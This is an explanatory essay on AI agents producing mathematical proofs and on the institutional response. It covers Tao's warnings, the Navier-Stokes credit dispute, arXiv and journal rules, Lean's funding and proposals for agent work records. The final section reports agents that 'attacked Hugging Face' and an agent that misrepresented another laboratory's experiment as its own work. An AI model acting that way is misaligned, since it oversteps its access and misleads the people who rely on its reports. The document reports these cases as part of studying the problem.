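On 9 October, three days after OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts, Tao gave a lecture at Caltech called "Math 2.0". The Indian Express reports his claim that continuing to get better only at solving problems has become "actively harmful" to the field's future. He compared open problems to lighthouses, which help people explore a landscape but are not destinations. In his view, failed attempts and partial progress can be worth more than the solution, and reaching it too quickly can stop people from exploring other approaches.

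The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero* reports Tao's view that people who struggle with a proof gain expertise, find new questions and record instructive dead ends, whereas an AI-assisted proof can go straight from the conjecture to the result. When only people solved hard problems, the number of problems solved was a fair measure of how much they had learned, because they could hardly solve one without learning from it. With agents, problems can be solved without that learning. At a Stanford symposium in the spring, Tao proposed judging success instead by "whether someone can give a talk about it and take questions", as quoted in The Stanford Daily's *Stanford symposium brings together Fields medalists and AI researchers* (2026).

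He had also warned that good writing no longer indicates a good argument. Terrible mathematicians used to write terribly too, and would emphasise the wrong things, but "AI has broken that signal", he told Live Science. Kusumegi and colleagues found that complex prose has become a worse guide to quality, which gives his claim some independent support. Tao thinks that making AI systems write their proofs in a formal language would, in principle, solve most of the problem. The danger of being misled by good writing is therefore greatest for manuscripts without Lean code.

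The claim of harm is harder to assess, because it is partly a forecast and partly a judgment about what mathematics is for. Tao told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI makes his papers richer, with more graphics, code and literature research, but that he still does the core of the work with pen and paper. He is a good source on his own practice, but his account is little guide to the rest of the field, where others may work quite differently.

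The 25 signatories of the open letter, which predates the October release by about a month, make a similar case. In Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians*, they call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding, and say that companies often rush to announce results without a proper write-up or citations of earlier work. In The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’*, the Association for Human Mathematics responds to the release itself, saying that publishing over 700 files at once demonstrates power, not scholarship.

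Some of the downsides are personal. Hugo Duminil-Copin, another Fields medallist, opened the 722 manuscripts one evening and found solutions to 16 problems he had worked on for years. e15's *Špičkový matematik se v noci rozplakal* reports that he cried so hard that he woke his daughter. Peter Scholze, whose doubts about his own proof led to the Liquid Tensor Experiment, endorsed the Leiden Declaration. The Next Web quotes him as saying that he thinks about mathematics without AI and generally avoids reading AI-generated text.

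profbachman's *The Leiden Declaration* criticizes the declaration as one-sided about AI's effects on society and points out that it avoids the hard question of whether mathematicians should reject a formally verified proof that no human understands and, if not, what they should do with it. Buzzard is calm about such proofs. He told Live Science that some papers already have 20 authors who each understand only their own part, "and that's fine". But a reader who gets stuck on one of those papers can ask whoever wrote that part, while there may be no one to ask about any part of an agent's proof.

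Tao also worries about the use of AI outside mathematics. He named power grids, air traffic control, drug development and chip design in a talk at UCLA on 16 October, described in ITHome's *陶哲轩警告：人类把思考交给 AI，危险可能很快到来*. In these fields, an AI system's solution may satisfy the mathematical model perfectly but fail in reality because it exploits a gap in the model. The statement check addresses the same kind of problem in mathematics, but here a mistake could cause a blackout.

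### Mathematicians who welcome the change

Mitchell Taylor's report on checking his own papers in Lean is one of the most detailed accounts of how AI has changed a researcher's work. In February 2026 a collaborator suggested that language models could now formalize their proofs, and within a month they had formalized two of their joint papers. More than a dozen colleagues have since formalized their own papers. One of them, Lukas Liehr, had never used Lean before March and has now produced several million lines of code.

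Taylor says one benefit is that he can take more risks. A paper of more than 100 pages in his field, differential equations, typically has five or six separate parts that must fit together. If Lean has confirmed one part, he can try something bolder in the next without worrying about the first. He uses fully automatic formalization to check quickly that a theorem is right, and guides the definitions himself when he wants to explore how a proof is put together. He thinks formalizing by hand gives perhaps the deepest understanding. His colleagues are people he set out to persuade, though, and we don't hear from anyone who tried formalization and gave up.

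Others welcome new results as well as new checks. When an AI system settled a problem that Paul Erdős had posed eight decades earlier, Noga Alon of Princeton called the result a "spectacular solution", according to The Washington Post's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (2026). Thomas Bloom of Manchester wrote that AI was helping mathematicians to explore "the cathedral of mathematics" more fully. Marc Lackenby of Oxford worked on a problem in group theory with a Google DeepMind assistant, which gave him a proof and pointed out a gap in it that he then filled. At the Stanford symposium, the Fields medallist Michael Freedman said that verified proofs of things mathematicians care about but don't understand would be fascinating, "kind of like space aliens landing".

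The two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest. Taylor and Lackenby used AI on problems they already understood well, and could judge its output. The October statements object to a company releasing hundreds of results and leaving other people to work out what they mean.

### Navier–Stokes: the mathematical claims

These concerns came together in September 2026 in a dispute about the equations of fluid motion. For a fluid of constant density, the Navier–Stokes equations are

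∂**u**/∂*t* + (**u** · ∇)**u** = −∇*p* + ν∇²**u** + **f**, with ∇ · **u** = 0,

where **u** is the fluid's velocity, *p* its pressure, ν its viscosity and **f** an outside force. The left side is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid, and the right side lists what causes it. The second equation says that the fluid can't be compressed. With no viscosity, these become the Euler equations.

A long-standing question is whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning its speed grows without limit in a finite time. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. The official formulation has four statements. Flows stay smooth under A and B, and can break down under C and D.

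On the night of 7 September, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced that he and Levent Alpöge had proved blow-up for the Euler equations with a smooth outside force. Alpöge worked on this in a personal capacity, two months before he announced the Riemann proof. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI announced its results 12 hours later. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) claims to prove statements C and D, which concern a viscous fluid with a smooth force acting on it. It also claims blow-up for the Euler equations without a force. The prize result doesn't settle whether a viscous fluid can blow up when no force acts on it.

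OpenAI gave different versions of the problem to separate groups of agents. Nearly 100 agents solved the Euler problem in about 50 hours. The company then moved agents from other prize problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler solution, and used its coding tool Codex to pass useful ideas between groups. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents working at once and finished about 88 hours after the effort began. By the company's account, people redirected the search at several points.

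Both sides used Lean. According to The Next Web, on the first day Buckmaster and Alpöge had posted preprints with code that anyone could check, while OpenAI had described its result to journalists without publishing the proof. OpenAI's announcement includes a written proof and a formalization, which took GPT-6 Astra another 17 hours. The Indian Express mentions a later preprint that argues the formal proof doesn't correspond to the argument in the paper. If so, the theorem could still be true, provided the formal statement is right and the kernel made no mistake, but the written argument, the one people would learn from, would not have been formally checked.

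Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) observes that Lean now works as a time-stamp, which lets people claim a theorem before they have written it up in a form others can follow. A race for priority then rewards whoever's proof compiles first, even if the explanation comes later. Buckmaster and Alpöge held back a further result, on Navier–Stokes with weakened viscosity, because Lean hadn't finished checking it.

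### Navier–Stokes: the dispute over credit

Neither side disputes that OpenAI began its work after hearing a rumour connected with Alpöge, or that the two sides talked on 6 September. OpenAI acknowledges that Buckmaster and Alpöge were first with the forced Euler result, and says it doesn't intend to claim the prize. On other points we have only what each side says.

| Point | Buckmaster's account | OpenAI's account |
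|---|---|---|
| How the effort began | News of his and Alpöge's progress had reached OpenAI | It heard that two prize problems had fallen, and later realised that the rumour concerned them |
| The use of a force | Almost nobody else was taking this route, so it was a "bright red flag" | Its agents worked on every official version of the problem |
| Data from the pair's use of Codex | He doesn't know whether OpenAI used it | Nobody saw their work, but it can't rule out that de-identified data helped to improve its models |
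| Authorship | Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI wanted Alpöge removed because he works at Anthropic | Bubeck denies trying to take away Alpöge's credit; OpenAI says it offered a joint announcement |

The authorship allegation is the most serious. Clubic's *OpenAI accusé d'avoir doublé des chercheurs sur un problème mathématique hors norme* reports Buckmaster's claim that one of OpenAI's proposals was that he alone write a paper about its proof. He refused. Hindustan Times reports that Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory". The Next Web's *OpenAI's Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* adds that Bubeck apologised for one remark and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backed him within the hour. The talks were private, and neither the denial nor the apology establishes what was said about authorship.

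OpenAI's explanation for the use of a force is plausible, because statements C and D allow one and anyone who gave agents all four statements would have covered that route. The data question is harder to settle. Clubic notes that OpenAI trains on data from individual accounts unless the user opts out, but not on data from business accounts. OpenAI points out that the proofs differ significantly, which is evidence against direct copying but doesn't rule out a smaller influence through training.

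Even if OpenAI's account is right in every detail, OpenAI still owed something to other people's work. A rumour that a famous problem has been solved is valuable because it suggests that the problem can be solved, but a paper's author list doesn't credit that kind of help.

Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa also have a claim to credit, because they had developed the approach of using a force. "We're a little bit in shock," Córdoba told Scientific American. The magazine also found that an earlier result by Astra had combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019, which OpenAI's first press release seemed to ignore. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, still called the result "creative and at the same time elementary".

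OpenAI later began consulting the advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study about how to release such work. In November, Alpöge praised the company's "good taste" in mathematics in his note on the Riemann Hypothesis. Hindustan Times, reporting on that note, still counted the Poincaré conjecture as the only solved prize problem.

### Who can pay for a proof

Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI estimates the Navier–Stokes proof cost "millions of dollars". According to Live Science, the company says a similar effort would cost a customer $15 million. Other results have cost far less. In *Mathematicians need to act*, tasmin, a specialist in percolation theory, reports that ten results OpenAI announced in the summer took about $2,000 in tokens altogether, or about $200 each. That figure excludes the cost of training the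 model and paying the researchers.

Many research grants could cover $200, but hardly any could cover $15 million. Even researchers with enough money couldn't have bought access, because OpenAI used an internal model that it didn't sell. The advisory group warns that this could create a two-tier system in which AI companies get far ahead of everyone else. Its members asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on such models, and OpenAI released the 722 manuscripts about a week later.

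Cheap access might be disruptive too. Vamsi Pritham Pingali of the Indian Institute of Science told The Indian Express that "the journal economy will collapse" if a model as good as a Fields medallist becomes available for $100 a month. Vaishnavi Sundararajan of the Indian Institute of Technology in Delhi objected to the unpaid labour of checking proofs that may not have been written for people to read. The newspaper chose whom to quote, so we can't tell from these two comments how common such worries are in India or elsewhere.

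The Leiden Declaration calls for public computing infrastructure as an alternative to the companies' systems. That would help most if universities also had strong models to run on it. In China, the Yau Laboratory Alliance, which began in October with eight institutions, aims to build a network of more than 1,000 scientists working on specialised models for mathematics. Tao has suggested another kind of infrastructure, libraries of rough machine-made proofs that people then refine, though someone would have to pay those people.

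### Problems for beginners

A good problem for a doctoral student is new, but small enough for a beginner to solve in a few years. Agents can now solve many such problems in days. Pingali says OpenAI's model has "solved entire research programmes", leaving young researchers little time to adapt. Bumiller reports in *Why one of the world's greatest mathematicians is on a 'war footing'* that Tao also fears young researchers may lose years of work. If an agent solves a student's problem first, the student may lose the thesis that was supposed to lead to a job, while a senior professor in the same position would still be employed.

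In March, Tao had been more hopeful. According to a summary of his talk on a forum run by OpenAI (2026), he expected that as routine work took less effort, choosing problems and checking results would become the scarce skills, and he hoped that junior mathematicians would take the lead more often. The two views are compatible if students can learn to choose problems well without first solving many themselves, but nobody knows yet whether they can. Daniel Litt, who attended a summit at OpenAI's offices in August, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that he sees a chance that human expertise in mathematics will be "totally lost".

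Tao and others propose more human-centred training and stronger oral defences, in which students answer questions about their theses in person. This applies Tao's Stanford test to students. An examiner can check whether a candidate understands a proof, regardless of who or what wrote it, by asking what would happen if one of the assumptions changed. But a defence comes at the end of a doctorate, so a student who has relied on an agent for four years may not discover how little they understand until then.

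## Institutional rules and proposals for reform

A university can withhold a degree from a student who can't explain their own thesis. Journals, preprint archives and prize committees have similar power over published results, because each controls something authors want. Most of their rules on AI date from 2023 or later, and some are much easier to enforce than others.

### Authorship and disclosure

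In February 2023 the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals on misconduct, ruled out AI authors. COPE (2023) reasons that an author must take responsibility for the work, and a tool can't. A tool isn't a legal entity either, so it can't declare a conflict of interest or manage a copyright agreement. Authors must state in the methods section which tool they used and how, and they are liable even for the parts a tool produced. The American Mathematical Society has adopted COPE's statement for its publications, according to AMS's *Use of Artificial Intelligence*.

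The AI guidance from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) also covers editors and referees. ICMJE (2026) announced a new section on AI in its January update. Under ICMJE's *V. Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, anyone who uses an AI tool to write, edit or review a paper should disclose which tool they used and why. Editors and referees should not upload a manuscript to a system that can't assure confidentiality unless the authors explicitly agree.

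The ban on AI authors is meant to prevent papers with errors that nobody has to answer for. An editor can enforce it by reading the list of authors. Disclosure of AI use lets readers judge how a result was produced, but an editor usually can't tell when authors have left something out. Jimenez and colleagues call disclosure "impossible to police and enforce" at present, and say it is unclear whether the rules change what researchers do. AI detectors are a poor basis for punishment because they also flag some human writing. A disclosure rule is probably most useful after something else has gone wrong, when it gives a journal grounds to act against authors who hid their methods.

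The confidentiality rule addresses the risk that unpublished ideas will leak through an AI system. Editors can't see what a referee pastes into a chatbot, but a journal could reduce the temptation by providing its own secure system. The rule wouldn't have helped Mestre, the biologist in the enzyme dispute, because he uploaded his drafts himself.

### Three measures at arXiv

arXiv's volunteer moderators decide whether a submission is suitable for the archive, but they don't referee it. arXiv requires authors to report significant use of AI, and holds each author responsible for the whole paper. Within a year it added three measures to deal with the volume of AI-assisted work.

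In October 2025, arXiv's computer science section began requiring review articles and position papers to pass peer review elsewhere first. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, explains that AI had made papers with no new results quick and easy to write. The Decoder reports that arXiv had never officially accepted either type of paper, although moderators used to let some in.

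In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs that section, announced a one-year ban for authors whose submissions contain "incontrovertible evidence" that they didn't check a language model's output. According to 404 Media, he argues that readers can't trust anything in such a paper. In October arXiv limited each person to two new submissions a month, in addition to its 2024 limit of three under consideration at once.

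| Measure | Failure it addresses | Enforcement | A way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside peer review for review articles and position papers | Papers that take little effort and report nothing new | Moderators ask whether the paper has passed review | Presenting a review as original research |
| One-year ban | Authors who don't read what a model wrote | A detection program and complaints from readers | Removing the obvious traces |
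| Two submissions a month | A few authors using up moderators' time | Counting | Taking turns to upload |

CERN Courier (2026) gives examples of evidence that would justify a ban, such as citations to papers that don't exist, or a chatbot's note telling the author to fill in the real numbers from an experiment. Because the standard of evidence is high, the ban should rarely affect careful authors, but it will also miss a great deal. An agent that looked up every reference would leave none of these traces, even if its experiment were worthless. In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), research-integrity specialists welcomed the ban but warned that arXiv may be unable to enforce it at scale. arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, says that detection tools soon become obsolete as models improve and users adapt.

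The monthly limit is easier to enforce because it applies regardless of quality. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls it a stopgap. Monthly submissions had doubled in two years to 40,363 in September 2026, and they generated almost 9,000 support tickets, about 22 for every 100 submissions. According to Dietterich, quoted in the Insider, a relatively small share of authors send in many poor papers and take up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time. If so, a limit per person is a sensible response, though it would do little about thousands of new authors who each send one poor paper.

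Rejected papers count towards the limit, but a joint paper counts only against the person who uploads it, so five co-authors could still post ten papers a month between them. One person would need 30 years to upload all of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts, but OpenAI published them itself. Jones (2026) reports in *How can research platforms deal with the ‘slop’ deluge?* that the limit has also intensified a wider debate about how to protect the literature from low-quality AI output.

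Other sites are trying to host machine-written work separately. RMF24's *Upadek cennego archiwum. Naukowcy tracą kontrolę na rzecz AI?* describes Hexagon, which collects AI-generated "pre-preprints" that people still need to verify and understand. Jimenez and colleagues mention Parallel arXiv, an experiment with a separate, automated review process for AI-generated papers. Separation saves moderators time, but it relies on authors to admit that a machine wrote the paper.

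### Conferences, Mathlib and the Clay prize

At machine-learning conferences, AI may write both the paper and the review. Ma cites a report in *Nature* that 21 per cent of the reviews for one major AI conference were AI-generated. A ban on AI reviews would address the risk that models approve one another's mistakes, but enforcing it would again depend on detectors. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) says that such bans are common and that many referees secretly ignore them.

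A conference can avoid the detection problem by running the AI reviewer itself and labelling its reports, as AAAI-26 did in its pilot. EMNLP 2026, a conference on language processing, used the ReviewerToo system to study the quality of AI-assisted reviews. For AI-written papers, the nearest precedent is Sakana's agreement with the ICLR workshop, but that depended on the company's cooperation.

Mathlib could fill up with code that passes Lean but that nobody can maintain. It therefore doesn't accept AI reviews, and it can enforce this because human reviewers decide what enters the library. This leaves a long queue of submissions waiting for review. A newer project, Tau Ceti, accepts AI-written mathematics that builds on Mathlib. People decide what it should cover, and AI reviewers look for faults using published criteria. Mathlib doesn't depend on Tau Ceti, so a bad definition there can't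 spread to Mathlib.

The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the Millennium Prizes, has the slowest procedure. International Business Times reports that a solution must appear in a qualifying publication, at least two years must then pass, and mathematicians must generally accept the solution. These conditions guard against certifying a result too early, and the institute can enforce them by withholding the prize money.

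When Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, there was no paper, so the two-year waiting period after publication could not begin. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day, and waiting is unlikely to reveal a false step that several checkers missed. The delay could still give people time to understand the argument and settle disputes over credit. For proofs that no machine has checked, the wait is useful only if someone checks the proof during it. The full Kepler proof appeared in 2006, and the Flyspeck team didn't finish verifying it until 2014.

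"General acceptance" is also ambiguous. Mathematicians can accept that a theorem is true because Lean verified its proof, or accept a proof because they have followed it. The distinction hardly mattered when reading a proof was the only way to confirm it.

### Who answers for a certified mistake

Stoyanov and Ilieva offer a way to separate the people and machines that did the work from the people who answer for it. They describe each claim *g* with four quantities:

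- *O*(*g*) is how far language models rather than people did the work, from 0 to 1.
- *V*(*g*) is 1 if the researchers have completed the required checks, and 0 otherwise.
- *P*(*g*) is 1 if they present the claim as warranted, and 0 otherwise.
- *R*(*g*) is the set of people who take responsibility for presenting it.

Their condition is

*P*(*g*) = 1 ⇒ *V*(*g*) = 1 and *R*(*g*) ≠ ∅.

Under this condition, nobody may present a claim as warranted unless the checks are complete and at least one person takes responsibility. *O* doesn't appear in the condition, so the same rule applies however much of the work a machine did. *V* = 1 means only that the checks are finished. If the checks show that the claim lacks support, the researchers must revise or drop it. The responsible researcher must also have been able to question, redirect or reject the work throughout, so a signature alone isn't enough.

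The Riemann proof is a hard test because no person had read all of it when it was released. Stoyanov and Ilieva say that verification includes examining the inferential steps as appropriate to the claim, and that a responsible person must understand the essential chain of evidence. If this means that people must follow the mathematical argument themselves, *V* was still 0 after the communities had certified the proof. In that case, nobody could have presented the theorem as established, even though machines had checked its steps more thoroughly than referees check most papers.

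The framework works better if we treat "the theorem is true" and "this is why it is true" as separate claims.

| | The theorem is true | This is why it is true |
|---|---|---|
| What supports the claim | A correct formal statement, three standard axioms and several independent checkers | An argument that people can follow |
| *V* after the communities' certification | 1 | 0 |
| People who could take responsibility | Alpöge and the specialists who certified the result | None yet for the whole argument |

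A specialist can understand and defend everything in the first column without reading 17 million lines. On this interpretation, the communities were right to certify the theorem, and Alpöge was right to warn that his account of the argument might be wrong. A researcher who accepts the stricter interpretation would reply that the essential chain of a proof is the argument itself. But that interpretation would also rule out relying on long computations, which mathematicians have done since the four-colour theorem.

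Stoyanov and Ilieva hold that authors who submit unchecked claims pass their own duties on to the referees. By that standard, OpenAI should have presented any manuscript it hadn't adequately checked as a candidate result, which the framework allows.

Suppose the Riemann proof turned out to be wrong because every checker shared an undiscovered bug. Nobody would necessarily deserve punishment, since an honest mistake after careful checks isn't misconduct. But Alpöge would still have to withdraw the claim, and the communities would have to withdraw their certification. The checkers' developers would have to repair the bug and work out which other proofs it affected. If the fault were in the formal statement, the people who approved that statement would also have to explain how they missed the error.

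arXiv's rule that every author answers for the whole paper is harder to apply when a paper has many authors, as with the physicists Hardwig described, who couldn't check one another's work. In practice arXiv makes exceptions. Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that if a member of a collaboration of thousands submitted an offending paper without clearance, arXiv would leave the main penalty to the collaboration and wouldn't suspend everyone. arXiv also holds co-authors responsible only if they agreed to be listed.

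Mo proposes naming the person responsible for verifying each AI contribution. This makes it clear whom to ask about each part, but not who checks that the parts fit together. In Flyspeck, for example, the weakest point was the hand translation between two proof checkers. A team that adopted Mo's rule would also need to name someone to check the connections between parts.

### Who pays for the verifier

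Anthropic and OpenAI build agents, decide which results to announce, and employ some of the people who describe how the agents produced those results. Lean is the main outside check on the agents' mathematics, so its funding matters.

The Lean Focused Research Organization (Lean FRO), a non-profit, has developed Lean since July 2023. It names its supporters, who include the financier Alex Gerko and several foundations. In July 2025 it announced $10 million from Gerko, half for its own work and half for an initiative to support Mathlib. In February 2026 Harmonic, whose AI system Aristotle writes Lean proofs, made its first donation. In July 2026 Amazon's automated reasoning group announced the largest single donation in Lean FRO's history. Lean's creator and chief architect, Leonardo de Moura, works in the Automated Reasoning Group at Amazon Web Services.

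These ties are a conflict of interest. Harmonic benefits when people trust Lean's verdicts, and the person who leads Lean's development works for Lean's largest donor. Lean FRO doesn't name Anthropic or OpenAI as donors, but it doesn't claim its list is complete.

But a donor would find it very hard to buy a false verdict, because outsiders can run comparator and independent kernels themselves, and the Lean Kernel Arena shows publicly which checkers accept bad proofs. Rivals also have reasons to look for faults, as OpenAI's bug reports and Ramana Kumar's false Collatz proof showed. Lean's developers fixed these problems and described them openly.

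The safeguards do less to keep donors from influencing Lean's priorities. Companies that generate millions of lines of code might prefer faster checking to tools that help people read formal statements. There is no evidence that donors have influenced development in this way, but an independent kernel wouldn't reveal such influence. Unrestricted grants from many donors would reduce the risk.

The problem is worse in experimental science, where outsiders can't cheaply repeat the check. Google DeepMind, which has a laboratory inside the Francis Crick Institute in London, pays independent scientists to test hypotheses that its agents helped to produce. This gets more ideas tested, but scientists who hope for another grant may hesitate to publish a failure that would embarrass the company.

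Medical journals have long dealt with companies that pay for trials of their own drugs. ICMJE's January update also covered sponsor agreements, academic freedom, the reporting of financial support and authors' access to data. Similar rules for AI companies could guarantee scientists access to the full data and the right to publish whatever they find.

### Records that agents keep as they work

Several proposals would make an agent's work easier to inspect. Stoyanov and Ilieva want the agent to keep an "epistemic record" while it works, listing each intermediate claim and the grounds for the next. The lead researcher could go through the record in order and ask for more detail at any step. If a step might have come from someone else's unpublished work, the researcher could ask the model's supplier or an independent auditor to investigate. Such a record might have helped settle the enzyme dispute.

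Mo wants research software to log prompts, outputs and model versions automatically, and to flag every conclusion that depends on a file that has changed. Jimenez and colleagues suggest that journals could ask for a machine-readable history of each paper, along with code that others can run.

Keeping these records takes storage, computing time and extra work from researchers, and it puts private data at risk. The main objection, which Stoyanov and Ilieva acknowledge, is that a model's account of its reasoning may not reflect how it reached the answer. This matters less for validity, because people can test each recorded step on its own merits, than for credit, because disputes over credit are about where an idea really came from. Reading the records also takes time. Kirgis and colleagues spent more than a hundred hours on the logs from their few agent runs. Engineers already use automatic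 logging for machine-learning experiments, but according to Mo, no major journal requires authors to submit such records.

Jimenez and colleagues also want to redesign other parts of science around verification. Software would check code, data, statistics and citations so that referees could concentrate on ideas. Funders would pay for independent reimplementations and attempts to refute results, and a person would have to approve any physical experiment that an AI system started. They acknowledge that nobody has settled whether the checking tools are trustworthy, that few funders track the variety of methods they support, and that people may stop thinking critically about the actions they approve. Some of them also developed Denario, an AI research system, so they have an interest in institutions that accommodate such systems.

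### More laboratories and better-equipped referees

Google DeepMind argues that agents have made ideas easy to generate, while testing them remains slow and expensive. It wants governments to open public laboratories to researchers who need to test an agent's predictions, and to build automated laboratories that many institutions can share. It also recommends giving scientists wide access to agents, preparing public data for agents to use, and letting referees use agents for tasks such as finding errors.

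The US National Science Foundation has already committed $100 million to a network of automated laboratories. But such laboratories suit only some fields, and Google DeepMind accepts that cells still need time to grow.

The main objection is that new laboratories can't keep up if ideas multiply faster than the capacity to test them. Agents would also have to get better at choosing which ideas to test. In an example from Google DeepMind, Gary Peltz of Stanford University chose two existing drugs that might treat liver scarring, and the company's AI co-scientist chose three. Neither of Peltz's drugs helped in tests on human liver cells, but two of the co-scientist's did. Random selection would put both effective drugs among the co-scientist's three 30 per cent of the time, so the result is promising but weak evidence. Google DeepMind makes such agents, so its call for wide access to them needs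 independent support.

### Papers as graphs of small claims

Ma proposes that authors supply a "blueprint" with each paper to make it easier to check. The blueprint is a graph of claims, evidence, assumptions and definitions, with links showing which items support, expand or contradict others. In an ordinary paper, a claim may be in the introduction, its evidence in an appendix and an important assumption unstated, so each reader has to reconstruct how they fit together. The idea comes from the blueprints that people use to formalize proofs in Lean, but outside mathematics no kernel can certify a link. The graph only makes it easier for a person or a model to inspect one step at a time.

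The author writes a blueprint once, and every reader who checks the paper can benefit. If a blueprint took 20 extra hours to write and saved each checker four (invented figures), five checkers would save as much time as the author spent. Many papers never get five careful checkers, so the case for writing a blueprint is strongest for results that others plan to build on.

The most serious objection follows from Ma's own argument that better AI won't solve the problem by itself, because people can exploit any system that rewards plausible work and makes checking laborious. An agent that can write a plausible paper can probably write a plausible blueprint as well. A false link would be easier to find than a false step in prose, but the graph could still leave out an inconvenient assumption, an omission of the kind AI referees missed in Litvak's test. The proposal also covers only whether the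 evidence supports the claims, so referees would still have to judge whether a paper is new or important. Ma has built a proof-of-concept prototype. A convincing trial would give some referees the paper alone and others the paper with its blueprint, then compare how many planted errors each group found and how long they took.

### Formalizing mathematics for people to use

Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, support that goal but disagree with enthusiasts who want AI agents to achieve it as soon as possible. They argue that when nobody seriously doubts a theorem, its formal proof is valuable only if people can use it to do more mathematics. They therefore want AI companies and mathematicians to coordinate on building a comprehensive, high-quality library.

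Avigad and colleagues' best evidence is a project on the densest packing of balls in higher dimensions. In February 2026 the company Math, Inc. used AI to formalize results that a group of mathematicians was already working on. The group tried to clean up the company's code for the eight-dimensional case but found it easier to start again, still with plenty of help from AI. Avigad and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's work on the unit distance conjecture and Anthropic's on the zeros of the zeta function, which improved understanding and have been built on by other mathematicians.

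Doing the work well is slower and uses the time of the few people who know both the mathematics and Lean. Avigad and colleagues nevertheless say that a "lousy formalization of existing results is worse than no formalization at all." They argue that a bad library could discourage people from making a good one, and that a grand failure could make recovery difficult or impossible. This answers the possible objection that a poor formalization does no harm because agents can improve it later, as when Anthropic's team cut the Riemann proof from 17 million lines to about 300,000 in days.

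Their evidence shows that bad code can be useless, but their claim of lasting damage is a prediction. Buzzard didn't abandon his own formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem after Anthropic finished one, although a younger researcher without secure funding might have. Several of the authors work on formal libraries, so they would benefit from a larger, more careful effort, but they also know better than most people what makes code reusable.

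Parts of the plan are under way. Mathlib and Buzzard's project aim for general results that others can use. Kim Morrison, who co-wrote the plan, launched Palomar in August 2026 as a registry of mathematics verified in Lean. A registry can help people find existing results, but somebody still has to judge whether each one is worth reusing.

### Agents that compete for computing power

Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone (2026), in *A Society of Researchers*, apply the institutions of science to AI agents. They argue that a large population of agents will organize itself whether or not anyone designs the organization, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face. They say it would be safer for people to set the rules first.

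"Research City" is a system of about 10,000 AI researchers. Some are principal investigators, who lead groups and belong to laboratories. A human "mayor" announces a topic and a budget, and each investigator decides whether to propose a project. Three AI judges separately score the proposals for sound method, value for money and boldness, and the best proposals receive computing time. Some investigators specialise in trying to refute other laboratories' results, and they compete for the same budget. The mayor can change the topics, the invited laboratories, the judges and the total budget, but can't assign anyone a task.

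The system has run several rounds, with about 150 proposals and a few dozen grants. The laboratories were asked only to improve the training of language models, and they began to study "growth", in which a small trained model becomes the starting point for a larger one. One laboratory reported that this reached the same quality with about 30 per cent less computing, even counting the computing used to train the small model. Results from three repeats of ordinary training varied by nearly a hundred times less than the reported gain, so luck in a single run can't easily explain it. But other laboratories that tested the claim didn't all agree, and the mayor has announced a new round to settle the question.

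Asaria and colleagues had not yet had outsiders review any of the papers. They also had not given the same computing budget to agents organized more simply, so nobody can tell whether the institutions helped. A fair comparison would have to include the computing used for the proposals and reviews.

The trial also reproduced familiar problems. One small call for proposals attracted nearly 100, because agents can write them with almost no effort. Asaria and colleagues are considering application fees and a limit on proposals from each laboratory, similar to arXiv's limit for each author. In another case, an agent looked through the jobs running on the shared computers, mistook another laboratory's experiment for its own earlier work or misrepresented it as such, and cited the results. The laboratories had separate identities and budgets, but the rules about who owned which result didn't apply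 on the machines they shared.
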